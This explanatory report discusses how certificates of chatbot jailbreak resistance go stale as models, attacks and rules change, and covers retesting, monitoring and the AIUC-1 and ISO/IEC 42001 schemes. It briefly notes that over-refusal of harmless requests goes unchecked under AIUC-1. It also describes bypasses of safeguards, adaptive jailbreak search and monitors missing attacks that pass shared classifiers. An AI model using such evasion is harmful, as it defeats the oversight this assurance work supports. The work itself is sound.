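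Filters can change just as quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended it three days later and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. In August the company retrained the biology classifier, which then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic announced both changes, but within two months customers had used three different systems called Fable 5.

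### Pinned versions, aliases, redirects and retirement

A company that rents a model requests it by name, and what the name guarantees depends on the provider. A pinned version is a fixed name that should always return the same model. An alias is a general name that the provider reassigns to newer models over time. The provider may also redirect requests for one model to another, or retire a model, which means it stops serving it.

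Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. Four of the six firms document aliases, and Mistral warns that changes can affect an alias's users without notice. Four offer pinned versions, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself will stay the same. That promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, which include much of what jailbreak testers measured. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes.

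Redirects are easy to miss because the customer's software keeps working. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the change in a changelog, but customers could not see it in the model's responses. Cloud companies can also switch models on a customer's behalf. According to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to begin on 9 March 2026, so a customer who did nothing would have received a different model.

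Retirement is more visible, though the notice can be short. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, but it gave three months for GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement and advises customers to compare outputs, response times and costs before switching. A company that makes claims about jailbreak resistance should also compare results on its attack tests. ChatGPT users may get even less time. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API.

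Recording the model's name with every answer helps, but the name doesn't show whether the provider has changed how it runs the model. In Facchini's audit, Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders clearly more strongly in October than it had five weeks earlier, although the recorded name was the same. A provider may also hide an intervention on purpose. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model launched with limits that weakened its answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document and, after complaints, agreed to make the limits visible. The limits restricted what the model would help with, so they did not weaken its safeguards, but a customer could not have detected them from a single answer.

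Customers often complain when a model gets worse at their work. They are much less likely to notice weaker safeguards, because honest users seldom ask for what the safeguards block. A provider's update can silently change how a chatbot responds to every prompt in an application, so Badagi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of test prompts continuously. For jailbreaks, the set should include attacks that failed in the original test.

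When a provider suddenly withdraws a model, developers who use it at least get an error message. The software developer Willison (2026) was calling Fable 5 about once a minute when Anthropic suspended it on 12 June. One call succeeded, and the next returned an error advising him to use Opus 4.8. If a company's software had made that switch automatically, its chatbot would have stayed online with a model that the company's testers might never have attacked.

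### New attacks on an unchanged system

A chatbot still passes its old test when only the attacks change, and Fable 5 shows how quickly a new attack can appear. Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

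The bypass was consistent with the test result, since the testers had reported only that they found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic describes the bypass as narrow and says it exposed nothing weaker models could not do. Still, it showed within three days that the result could not be taken to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

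New attack tools can make a whole set of earlier results out of date. Testers who finished in January 2026 could not have used the automated attack that UK AISI introduced a month later. Old attacks also become less useful as tests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8, while adaptive search succeeded in 8.52%.

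The deploying company is in a poor position to notice a new attack. The person who finds one may keep it secret, and researchers usually report it to the provider, which can also look for suspicious patterns across all its customers. A company can monitor its own conversations and follow security news, but in June many of Fable 5's customers probably learned about the bypass only when the model became unavailable.

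### New requirements

A change in requirements is the easiest to notice because somebody has to write it down. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced new rules on 15 August, including changes on cybersecurity and AI agents, that took effect a month later. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, lists another revision effective 12 November 2026. A company that builds its chatbot on Claude may therefore have to meet new rules even if the chatbot has not changed.

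Sometimes the requirement and the system change together. For the August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, then retrained the classifier to follow them. A tester who applied the old rules in September would have counted some newly permitted answers as failures. Benchmarks change too. Maple and colleagues plan a version 1.1 with more attacks and more consistent human marking, so a grade from version 1.0 will soon be based on an older version of the test.

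If the testers kept the chatbot's answers, judges can mark them again under the new rules without repeating the attacks. This works only for subjects the original test covered. If a retailer decides in May that its chatbot must never promise an unauthorised refund, but the testers didn't try to obtain one in March, the old answers can't show whether the chatbot follows the new rule.

### The March result in April and after June

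In April, the March result still describes the chatbot as it was in March, but the company has to check whether it also describes the current one. The company should know whether its own staff have changed the system prompt, filters or tools, and it can compare the recorded model names. To look for unannounced changes by the provider, it has to repeat some of the attacks.

Facchini's audit gives a rough idea of how much can change in five weeks. Of the six models in the September 2026 round, three showed no detectable change in October and one had clearly changed. Another had changed only by the less strict statistical test, and Google had replaced the sixth. These figures concern bias, so they don't measure how likely a jailbreak result is to fail within a month, but it would still be careless to assume that nothing has changed. If the company finds no change and no relevant new attack,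 it can reasonably keep using the 0.6% bound in April for attacks like those in the March test.

That bound no longer applies to the chatbot after the model changed in June, whether or not the law treats the change as a "substantial modification". Some of the evidence may still be valid. Suppose the server logs show that an input filter stopped 450 of the 500 messages before they reached the model. If the company has kept the filter unchanged, the filter should stop those 450 again. The other 50 reached a model that the company no longer uses, and an attacker who adapts to the new model's answers will send different messages anyway.

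Another 500 failed attacks in June would support a new 0.6% bound on the success rate, but they would not show that the new model is as resistant as the old one. If the true success rate had tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%, there would still be a 22% chance that all 500 attacks would fail.

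## Retesting, monitoring and withdrawing a certificate

A certificate for a chatbot stays accurate only if somebody notices when the chatbot or the attacks on it change, tests again, and withdraws the certificate if the new result is bad enough. The certifier and the company should agree on this procedure before certification, because a company whose chatbot has just failed has little reason to cooperate.

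### Stating in advance what ends the certificate

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, recommends that a governance document state which events cause its claims to expire, how soon somebody must revalidate them even if no such event occurs, and who has to start the process. It draws on DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools, which requires a tool to be requalified after a change that affects how its outputs relate to the certification objectives. The applicant has to prove that a change has no such effect. Under the same rule, a chatbot company would have to show that an edit was harmless, rather than the certifier having to show that it was dangerous.

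The paper, from June 2026, found no AI governance instrument that stated when its claims expired, so by default all the claims remained valid indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification list the model version, safety configuration and deployment route it depends on, along with the criteria for what counts as a material change. If one of these conditions fails, the certification is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, sets out a framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate. Each authorisation must list the person who gave it, its expiry date, the events that would invalidate it sooner and the monitoring that would detect them. Once an authorisation expires, the system is treated as having none.

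An expiry date makes the certificate lapse even if everyone forgets about the chatbot, but it doesn't protect against a change that happens the week after the certifier signs.

### Change notices

The change notices that ISO/IEC 17065 requires from the company will cover planned changes, such as the new model in June, but not a provider's silent update, which the company may not know about, or any edit that the company wrongly considers irrelevant. The certifier therefore can't rely on notices alone. The rules reproduced in IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) also require the certifier to consider other changes affecting certification, which can include new information it obtains after issuing the certificate. A published jailbreak that works on the certified chatbot would surely count as such information.

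The certifier then has to decide which changes need a retest. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies the Common Criteria distinction between minor and major changes to the EU's cybersecurity certification scheme, and lets several minor changes together count as a major one. Its examples of major changes include fixing an exploitable vulnerability, so under these rules a company that blocked a jailbreak would need a new evaluation. However, according to the text of the original regulation on the legal site Lexaris, a certificate can cover patches that the holder applies under a process the certifier has already assessed.

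In Srivastava's framework, the response to a change depends on which evidence the change affects. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and how strongly it depends on each. When one of those components changes, the size of the change determines what happens to the evidence.

| Size of the change | Evidence that depends critically on the component | Evidence that depends on it moderately | Evidence that depends on it slightly |
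|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms that it still holds | Keep it | Keep it |
| Minor | Repeat the test | A person confirms that it still holds | Keep it |
| Major | Discard it | Repeat the test | A person confirms that it still holds |

Suppose again that an input filter stopped 450 of the 500 March attacks. Those 450 results depend critically on the filter but only slightly on the model, so after the June change a person would only need to confirm that they still hold. The other 50 results depend critically on the model, so the certifier would have to discard them.

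This is more precise than discarding all the evidence after every update, but somebody has to decide what counts as a patch, and the company has an interest in classifying each update as minor. Srivastava also excludes the accumulation of patches from the framework and tells adopters to set their own limit.

Even an honest notice can be wrong about what a change affects. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that developers declare the area an update should alter, such as medical questions. Testers then run the old and new versions on the same traffic and count every changed decision outside that area as leakage. In its experiments with medical and legal updates, models also changed answers outside the declared area. Average accuracy there stayed about the same, so a test of accuracy alone would have passed the updates. A company could use the same method to check whether an edit about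 refunds had changed what its chatbot refuses.

Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger recertification, including how much a system's capability must change. Financial auditors have materiality thresholds for deciding when an error matters, but AI auditors have no equivalent. A certifier of jailbreak resistance can partly avoid the problem by running a short attack test after every change, regardless of how the change is labelled, and ordering a full test if the result gets worse. This would catch large unforeseen effects but often miss small ones. For example, if a chatbot's true attack success rate is 1%, there is about a 60% chance that 50 attempts will all fail.

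### Scheduled retests

Scheduled retests can catch changes that nobody reported. Brundage and colleagues would set the schedule by how fast each element changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use continuous automated checks for API behaviour or system configuration. They accept that the effect on risk should also influence the schedule.

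Srivastava's framework sorts risks into four tiers, based first on the severity of the possible harm and then on the number of people exposed, how well the safeguards have been tested, whether the evidence is current, and how quickly staff would detect a failure.

| Tier | Automated checks | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, most urgent | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
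| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

These intervals are illustrative defaults, and Srivastava states that nobody has validated the framework empirically. They are still more useful to a certifier than a single interval for every chatbot. A shop's chatbot and one that talks to teenagers about self-harm may run on the same model, and their test results may go out of date equally fast, but an outdated result for the second is much more dangerous.

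Existing schemes require less frequent checks than the upper tiers. Certifiers of management systems normally have to audit at least once a calendar year, according to the IAF, while AIUC-1, a voluntary scheme for AI systems, uses quarterly tests.

Suppose a scheduled retest includes a newly discovered attack that works 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, a tester who makes n of them has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once, so a 95% chance takes 299 tries. For the same chance, an attack that works 10% of the time takes 29 tries, and one that works 0.1% of the time takes 2,995.

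If the attack appears at a random moment, the average wait until the next test is half the interval between tests. Quarterly testing therefore leaves it unseen for about 45 days on average, and annual testing for about 183. The wait is longer if a test can miss the attack. With T days between tests and a chance q that each test finds the attack, the average delay is

T/2 + T × (1 − q)/q

| Schedule | Tries with the attack in each test | Chance that one test finds it | Average delay |
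|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 299 | 95% | 202 days |
| Quarterly | 299 | 95% | 50 days |
| Quarterly | 10 | 10% | 909 days |
| Weekly | 23 | 21% | 30 days |

A quarterly test that tries each attack ten times would take about two and a half years on average to find this one. The weekly schedule uses the same 299 tries per quarter as the larger quarterly test but finds the attack 20 days sooner. For automated attacks, a certifier should therefore prefer small, frequent tests to large, rare ones.

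These figures apply only if the tester uses the attack in question. A tester working only from a fixed list may never find an attack that is not on it, however often the test runs. Scheduled retests therefore need people and adaptive software to look for new attacks, as well as a stored list.

Frequent testing also gives the company more opportunities to train its chatbot on the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests, and point to similar arrangements that regulators run for food, medical devices and car emissions. That is hard to arrange for a live chatbot, because the attacks appear in the company's own logs. A certifier could instead hold back some attacks of each kind and later compare their success rate with that of the attacks already used. If the used attacks never succeed but the held-back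 ones succeed 5% of the time, the company has probably fixed the test items and left the underlying weakness. Blocking known attacks is still worthwhile, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the chatbot can resist unknown ones.

### Monitoring real conversations

Production monitoring means checking the chatbot's real conversations for signs of trouble, such as prohibited answers, a sudden rise in refusals or an unexpected model name in the logs. It can reveal attacks that no tester thought of, but it misses any jailbreak that the software doesn't recognise. If the monitor uses the same classifier as the chatbot's filter, an attack that gets past the filter will probably get past the monitor too.

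The absence of warnings from a monitor is therefore weak evidence of safety. Srivastava treats the absence of warnings from an unmonitored part of a system as an unresolved question and recommends testing the monitor too, for example through drills with deliberately caused failures. Even if staff respond correctly in all ten of ten drills, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of correct responses extends down to 69%.

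ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body, would make automated checks the basis of certification. Each round of measurement starts with a planned event, such as a release or a scheduled date, or an unplanned one, such as a security anomaly. Software then compares the results with agreed limits and updates the system's conformity status. In one invented example, a company checks a customer-support assistant for leaks of personal data every week and whenever it deploys a new version. The assistant passes if no more than 0.5% of its outputs and log entries contain personal data. A certifier's software could follow such results continuously and renew or revoke what ETSI calls a "living certificate".

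The main weakness of this arrangement is that the audited company normally defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and runs the measurements. ETSI makes the company liable for the integrity of the evidence and the certifier liable for deciding impartially, but an impartial decision has little value if the tests are weak. For example, the company could choose to test only against old jailbreaks and report a perfect score every week.

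Buyers may also mistake a live dashboard for live testing. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built software that decides whether an AI tool for finding bugs is still fit to approve changes to a program. When they changed the policy, the software updated its verdict in at most 1.1 milliseconds, using 80 stored runs of the tool instead of running it again. A dashboard built this way could refresh every second while relying on tests that are months old.

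Lupo and colleagues state this limit explicitly, and their software handles outdated evidence well. It rejects results from a different model and returns "inconclusive" when required evidence is missing. A certifier should copy that third status, because a dashboard with only "pass" and "fail" is likely to keep showing the last pass. The dashboard should also show the date of the last attack on the chatbot, the version attacked, and whether the attacker worked for the company.

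### Rewards and incident reports

A company can pay outsiders who report jailbreaks, as software firms do for security flaws. Rewards attract people with more varied skills and languages than any audit team has, and these people keep looking between scheduled tests. The test of Anthropic's filters mentioned earlier drew 405 participants, but a small retailer might attract very few. Some people will also keep a jailbreak to themselves because they want to use it or can sell it for more. A month without reports may therefore mean only that nobody was looking, or that someone found a jailbreak and didn't report it.

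Researchers also need assurance that the company won't ban or sue them for testing its chatbot. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which protect people who do safety research in good faith. A company can offer a simple version by publishing rules on what researchers may try and which account they should use.

Incident reports come from customers, staff or people harmed by an answer. They are the best evidence that a failure matters in practice, but they arrive after the harm, and the person who carried out the jailbreak is unlikely to send one. Under the rules in the IECEx checklist, the company must keep a record of complaints relating to the certification requirements, act on them, and show the record to the certifier on request. A scheme for chatbots should require the company to send the certifier serious reports at once, because the certifier may not otherwise know to ask.

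### How closely an auditor can watch

Brundage and colleagues grade audits of leading AI developers by how much confidence the audits' conclusions deserve. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much time and access the auditor has and how well the auditor can detect deception. They call the cost estimates below very uncertain.

| Level | Typical audit | Can detect | Can miss | Estimated cost |
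|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with interviews, internal documents and some continuous monitoring | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
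| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

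The March test would reach level 1 at best, and Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions at that level soon go out of date. At level 2, auditors confirm that the model they test is the one the company has deployed, so they would catch an unannounced switch at the time of the check. At level 3, auditors monitor the company continuously, so certifications downgrade automatically after material changes. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become feasible in 2027 if significant investment began soon.

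These prices would rule out certification for most small firms, and a scheme that only large companies can afford could protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer. However, the levels describe audits of companies that build frontier models, and a business that rents a model has no training runs to inspect. The McGill audit of four consumer chatbots cost about ten cents per completed attack in fees for outside models, so even a small firm can afford automated retests. Skilled human attackers remain expensive, but a certifier could spread their cost across many clients by reusing the attacks they find, although an attack becomes less useful as a secret test as more clients see it.

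### Deadlines, suspension and withdrawal

A time limit for fixes prevents a company from leaving a known jailbreak open until the next scheduled test. ETSI gives another invented example, in which a sales-forecasting system fails a check on 7 August. Its status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has until 15 August to fix the problem. Eight days would be far too long for a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon. But a very short limit might do more harm than good when a jailbreak produces only mild insults, because the quickest fix is often a crude filter that also blocks innocent questions.

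A company that rents its model may be unable to fix the underlying weakness. The deadline should therefore apply to stopping the prohibited output, which the company can do by adding a filter, changing models or switching off a feature.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier that confirms a failure can continue the certificate under conditions such as more frequent checks, reduce its scope, suspend it or withdraw it. *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, from the large certification company DNV, defines suspension as a time-limited status that ends in restoration or withdrawal, and withdrawal as permanent. DNV can suspend a management-system certificate if, for example, the holder does not respond adequately to problems DNV has identified or does not allow surveillance audits. The second ground is important for chatbots too, because a company that expects to fail a test might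 otherwise postpone it.

Reducing a certificate's scope is fair if the remaining claim is useful to buyers. If a chatbot fails only in French, the certifier could limit the certificate to English, provided the company stops offering the chatbot in French. But removing self-harm from the list of tested harms because the chatbot failed on it would mislead anyone who saw only the word "certified". Similarly, if a system has an unresolved serious risk, Srivastava requires the operator to have a tested control outside the model that prevents the harm. Limiting the system to 5% of users is not enough by itself, because those users still face the same danger.

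Suspensions in established fields tend to be long. According to UKAS's *Sanctions*, a suspended organisation should usually regain its accreditation within three months, or nine in exceptional cases. A chatbot might be running on a different model by then. A chatbot scheme should limit suspensions to weeks, after which the certifier withdraws the certificate and the company has to reapply.

Software could suspend a certificate faster than any committee, but an automatic rule might suspend one because of chance alone. Suppose the pass mark is a 1% attack success rate and the chatbot's true rate is 0.3%. The chatbot meets the requirement, but there is a 59% chance that at least one of 299 attempts will succeed, so a rule that suspended the certificate after any success would suspend it more often than not. Brundage and colleagues also caution auditors against overreacting to changes. For ordinary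 harms, the software should raise an alarm and a person should decide whether to suspend the certificate. For the most severe harms, where one success may cause a disaster, immediate suspension after a confirmed success is reasonable.

A company whose certificate is suspended or withdrawn must stop advertising the certification, but customers can still use its chatbot. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a stronger system for high-risk AI, which would need a valid certificate to operate. The issuing body could suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope, a revised policy threshold, or the discovery that the original evidence was wrong. This would protect users better, but a mistaken suspension would do much more harm, since a hospital or shop could lose a working system overnight.

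### A public register

Buyers can check a certificate only if the certifier publishes its current status. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certifiers to keep a directory that identifies each certified product, the standard and the client, but how much they publish depends on the scheme. At a minimum, the certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a particular certificate is valid. The European Commission has gone further by requiring ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to publish the security target for each certificate in its scheme, which is key to understanding what the certifier evaluated.

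A register should also keep a record of past failures. If it deleted withdrawn certificates, a company that had failed three times would look the same as one that had never applied. UKAS lists the organisations it has suspended and those whose accreditation ended in the past 12 months. It reports that from July to September 2026 it imposed five total suspensions and two total withdrawals. These sanctions applied to laboratories, inspection bodies and a certification body, not to products, but a chatbot register could do the same.

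A register exposes companies that keep advertising an old certificate. It can't show failures the certifier hasn't discovered, and it helps few members of the public if the chat window doesn't display the version number they need to look up.

### A plan for the company in the example

Suppose the company has the March test repeated under a proper scheme and receives a one-year certificate. The certifier keeps the 50 different attacks used in the test. The plan below suits a shop's chatbot with moderate risks. Its intervals are suggestions, since nobody has shown which work best.

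| Check | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Change notice | Before any change to the model, system prompt, filters or tools | The certifier runs a short attack test and a set of harmless requests; a new model needs a full test |
| Automated retest | Every week | The certifier's software tries each of the 50 stored attacks 23 times and repeats the harmless requests |
| Search for new attacks | Every quarter | Independent testers spend three days attacking the live chatbot; attacks that work join the stored set |
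| Outside reports | At any time | The company forwards serious reports to the certifier within one working day |
| Deadline for fixes | After a confirmed failure | The company has 24 hours to stop a severe prohibited output and 14 days for others, or the certifier suspends the certificate |
| Expiry | After 12 months | The company applies again, and the certifier starts from selection |

The weekly retest makes 1,150 attempts. At the McGill price of ten cents each, that costs about $115 a week, or $6,000 a year. If the software judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, a person will have to read about 23 false alarms a week. The quarterly search takes each tester 12 days a year and would probably be the largest expense.

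Under this plan, the company would tell the certifier about the June model before switching to it. The certifier would test the new model while customers kept using the old one, and the certificate would move to the new model only if it passed. If the company switched first, the certifier would suspend the certificate that day, even if nobody had yet jailbroken the new model.

If the provider changed the model without telling anyone, the company would have to rely on the weekly retest to detect it. If a stored attack's success rate rose from zero to 20%, the 23 tries in the next run would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. A rise to 1% would take about a month to detect on average. If somebody invented a new attack in July, the company would depend on an outside report, its own monitoring or the next quarterly search to find it, and an attacker who used it sparingly could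 escape all three.

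## Voluntary certification schemes for AI systems

Several voluntary schemes already cover AI, so the company in the example doesn't have to write its own. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, and AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent, a system that can act through tools as well as answer questions. UL Solutions certifies products that contain AI, and HITRUST certifies the security around AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance keeps a registry where companies can display certificates that others have issued. England's Department for Education has written requirements for AI products in schools, including one on jailbreaks, but hasn't appointed anyone to certify products against them. AILuminate is a benchmark and Singapore's accreditation is for testers, so neither produces a certificate for a chatbot.

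### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organisation

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. A company that wants a certificate first decides which of its AI systems the management system will cover, then assesses their risks and possible effects on people. It picks the controls that apply from an annex of 38 and must justify leaving out the others.

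The certifier's auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then examine records and interview staff to check whether the company does what the documents require. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two and a renewal audit before it expires.

A few of the controls are relevant to jailbreaks, including one that requires the company to define how it verifies and validates its AI systems and another on monitoring them in operation. A company could meet the first by running jailbreak tests before each release, but the standard doesn't specify which attacks to use or what success rate is acceptable. Suppose the company's written procedure is to try 20 old attacks before every release, and its records show that staff always did. An auditor might ask whether 20 attacks are enough for the risks the company has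 identified, but the procedure could well pass even if an attack outside the 20 would jailbreak the chatbot.

A successful jailbreak would not normally cause a company to lose its certificate. The auditor would be concerned, however, if the company had ignored reports of the jailbreak or skipped a test that its own procedure required.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to the general rules for anyone who certifies management systems. According to iTeh Standards' summary, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, the rules cover impartiality, conflicts of interest, auditors' knowledge of AI, and how a certifier defines the scope and plans the audit. This should make it harder for a certifier to send an auditor who knows little about AI. But even a better-qualified auditor is auditing the management system and has no duty to attack the chatbot.

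### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes much closer to the test the company had in March. Its owner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC planned to offer a standard for AI agents, audits against it, and insurance for the harm that agents cause. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the standard to SOC 2 and argued that independent bodies should test agents, as they do the crash tests on Toyota's cars.

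Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) reproduced the standard's 15 July 2026 release in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the submission, the release has 51 requirements in force, divided into six groups.

| Group | Requirements | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
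| Security | 10 | Have third parties attack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Have third parties test for harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Have third parties test for invented answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Decide which changes need approval, and by whom |
| Society | 2 | Implement or document guardrails against help with cyberattacks and weapons |

Some of the requirements are optional, and others apply only to certain agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that an internal agent with little data access has to meet fewer requirements than a customer-service agent that handles sensitive data.

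Each requirement comes with controls, the specific measures that an auditor looks for. Requirement B001, on third-party testing of adversarial robustness, matters most for jailbreaks. Its main controls are a classification of the attacks that could threaten the system, comprehensive adversarial tests at least every quarter, secure records of those tests, and a process for fixing what they reveal. The examples of suitable tests include jailbreak attempts. Five other requirements also call for third-party tests at least every quarter, covering harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, customer-defined risks, invented answers, and tool use.

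The company must also monitor the live system for jailbreak attempts, review the detection rules every quarter, and filter inputs in real time.

B001 sets no maximum attack success rate. It calls for assigning owners and deadlines for fixes according to the severity of each finding. This is sensible security practice, but a buyer cannot tell from the certificate how often attacks succeeded. None of the 51 requirements sets a minimum share of harmless requests that the agent must answer, and checking the input filter for false alarms is an optional control. An agent could therefore refuse many harmless requests without breaching a requirement.

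### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The process starts with scoping, in which the company settles which agent it wants to certify. Joe Sigman works for Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved for the scheme. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, divides the rest into four stages:

1. AIUC gathers the company's policies, technical documents and test procedures and looks for gaps.
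2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps, which can mean changing policies or the technology.
3. AIUC attacks the agent and tests it for faults such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and determines whether the agent and its controls conform to the standard.

Most companies take four to eight weeks. AIUC then reviews the assessment and issues the certificate.

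In AIUC-1 certification, AIUC runs the attacks, and an outside auditor, such as Schellman or BSI, assesses the controls. A buyer who sees a well-known audit firm's name beside the certificate might wrongly assume that the firm tried to jailbreak the agent. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The same page lists BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 among the reasons to choose BSI. Those accreditations are good evidence that BSI can audit a management system, but they come from outside bodies, whereas AIUC itself approves the auditors for AIUC-1. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional approval.

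The second stage is also unusual. ISO/IEC 17065 bars a product certifier from offering consultancy to its clients, because a certifier that has helped design a safeguard would then be judging its own work. AIUC's help with closing gaps may not always count as consultancy. Telling a client that it lacks an incident plan is fairly harmless, but helping it choose and configure an input filter and then testing that filter is much harder to reconcile with the rule.

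Buyers need to look most closely at a certificate's scope. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor with a safe support agent and an unsafe sales agent could certify only the first and put the certificate on its home page. AIUC has since suggested definitions to the Financial Stability Board for both an AI agent and the whole system around it, but a definition wouldn't stop a vendor from choosing its safest agent for certification.

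### Twelve months, with tests every quarter

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months and, according to CompliancePoint, stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. The scheme most resembles ISO/IEC 17067 type 6, which is for services, because AIUC repeatedly tests the running agent and an auditor reviews the company's controls every year.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The version that CompliancePoint describes has 49 requirements and lacks two that were in the July 2026 release, one on leaked credentials and one on insecure code written by agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits when companies decide they need more tests.

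Frequent revision suits a field in which attacks become outdated within months. But it also means that two companies with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements, so a buyer has to ask which release of the standard was used as well as when the certificate was issued. Revising the requirements also doesn't guarantee better test attacks, because those depend on the test set. According to Mindgard, AIUC expands that set each quarter too.

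Mindgard found no published remediation procedure or grace period for companies that fail a quarterly test, and advises them to ask their auditor beforehand. This is a serious gap for buyers, who cannot tell from any public rule whether the certificate would lapse at once or stay on display until the company fixed the problem. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

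The June change of model shows another limit. Under the accountability requirements, the company itself documents which changes need formal review, and it must run its own tests on those changes before release. An outside test isn't required until the next quarterly date, so customers could use the new model for up to three months before anyone independent attacks it. AIUC recommended a stricter rule to the Financial Stability Board, under which a change to the model, the system prompt, the safety settings or the threat environment should trigger a reassessment of whatever the change affects. AIUC's own certificate would be worth more to a buyer if such a change always led to an outside retest.

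### What the published test counts show

Companies that hold AIUC-1 certificates often publish how many tests they underwent. The automation company UiPath obtained its certificate in March 2026 after tests on "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios", according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, an agent it developed, had undergone more than 900 technical tests. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports more than 5,000 adversarial simulations for the voice company ElevenLabs.

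Ranking the three companies by these numbers would be a mistake. Mindgard explains that the 5,000 scenarios measure coverage across categories of attack, and that one category can contain many versions of the same attack. As with the 50 attacks in ten wordings, the number of attempts can be much larger than the number of different attacks.

The counts also mix jailbreaks with other tests. KPMG's 900 tests included questions in high-risk subjects and checks for invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. If all 900 had been jailbreak attempts and all had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.33%. If only a fifth had been jailbreak attempts and all of those had failed, the bound would be about 1.7%.

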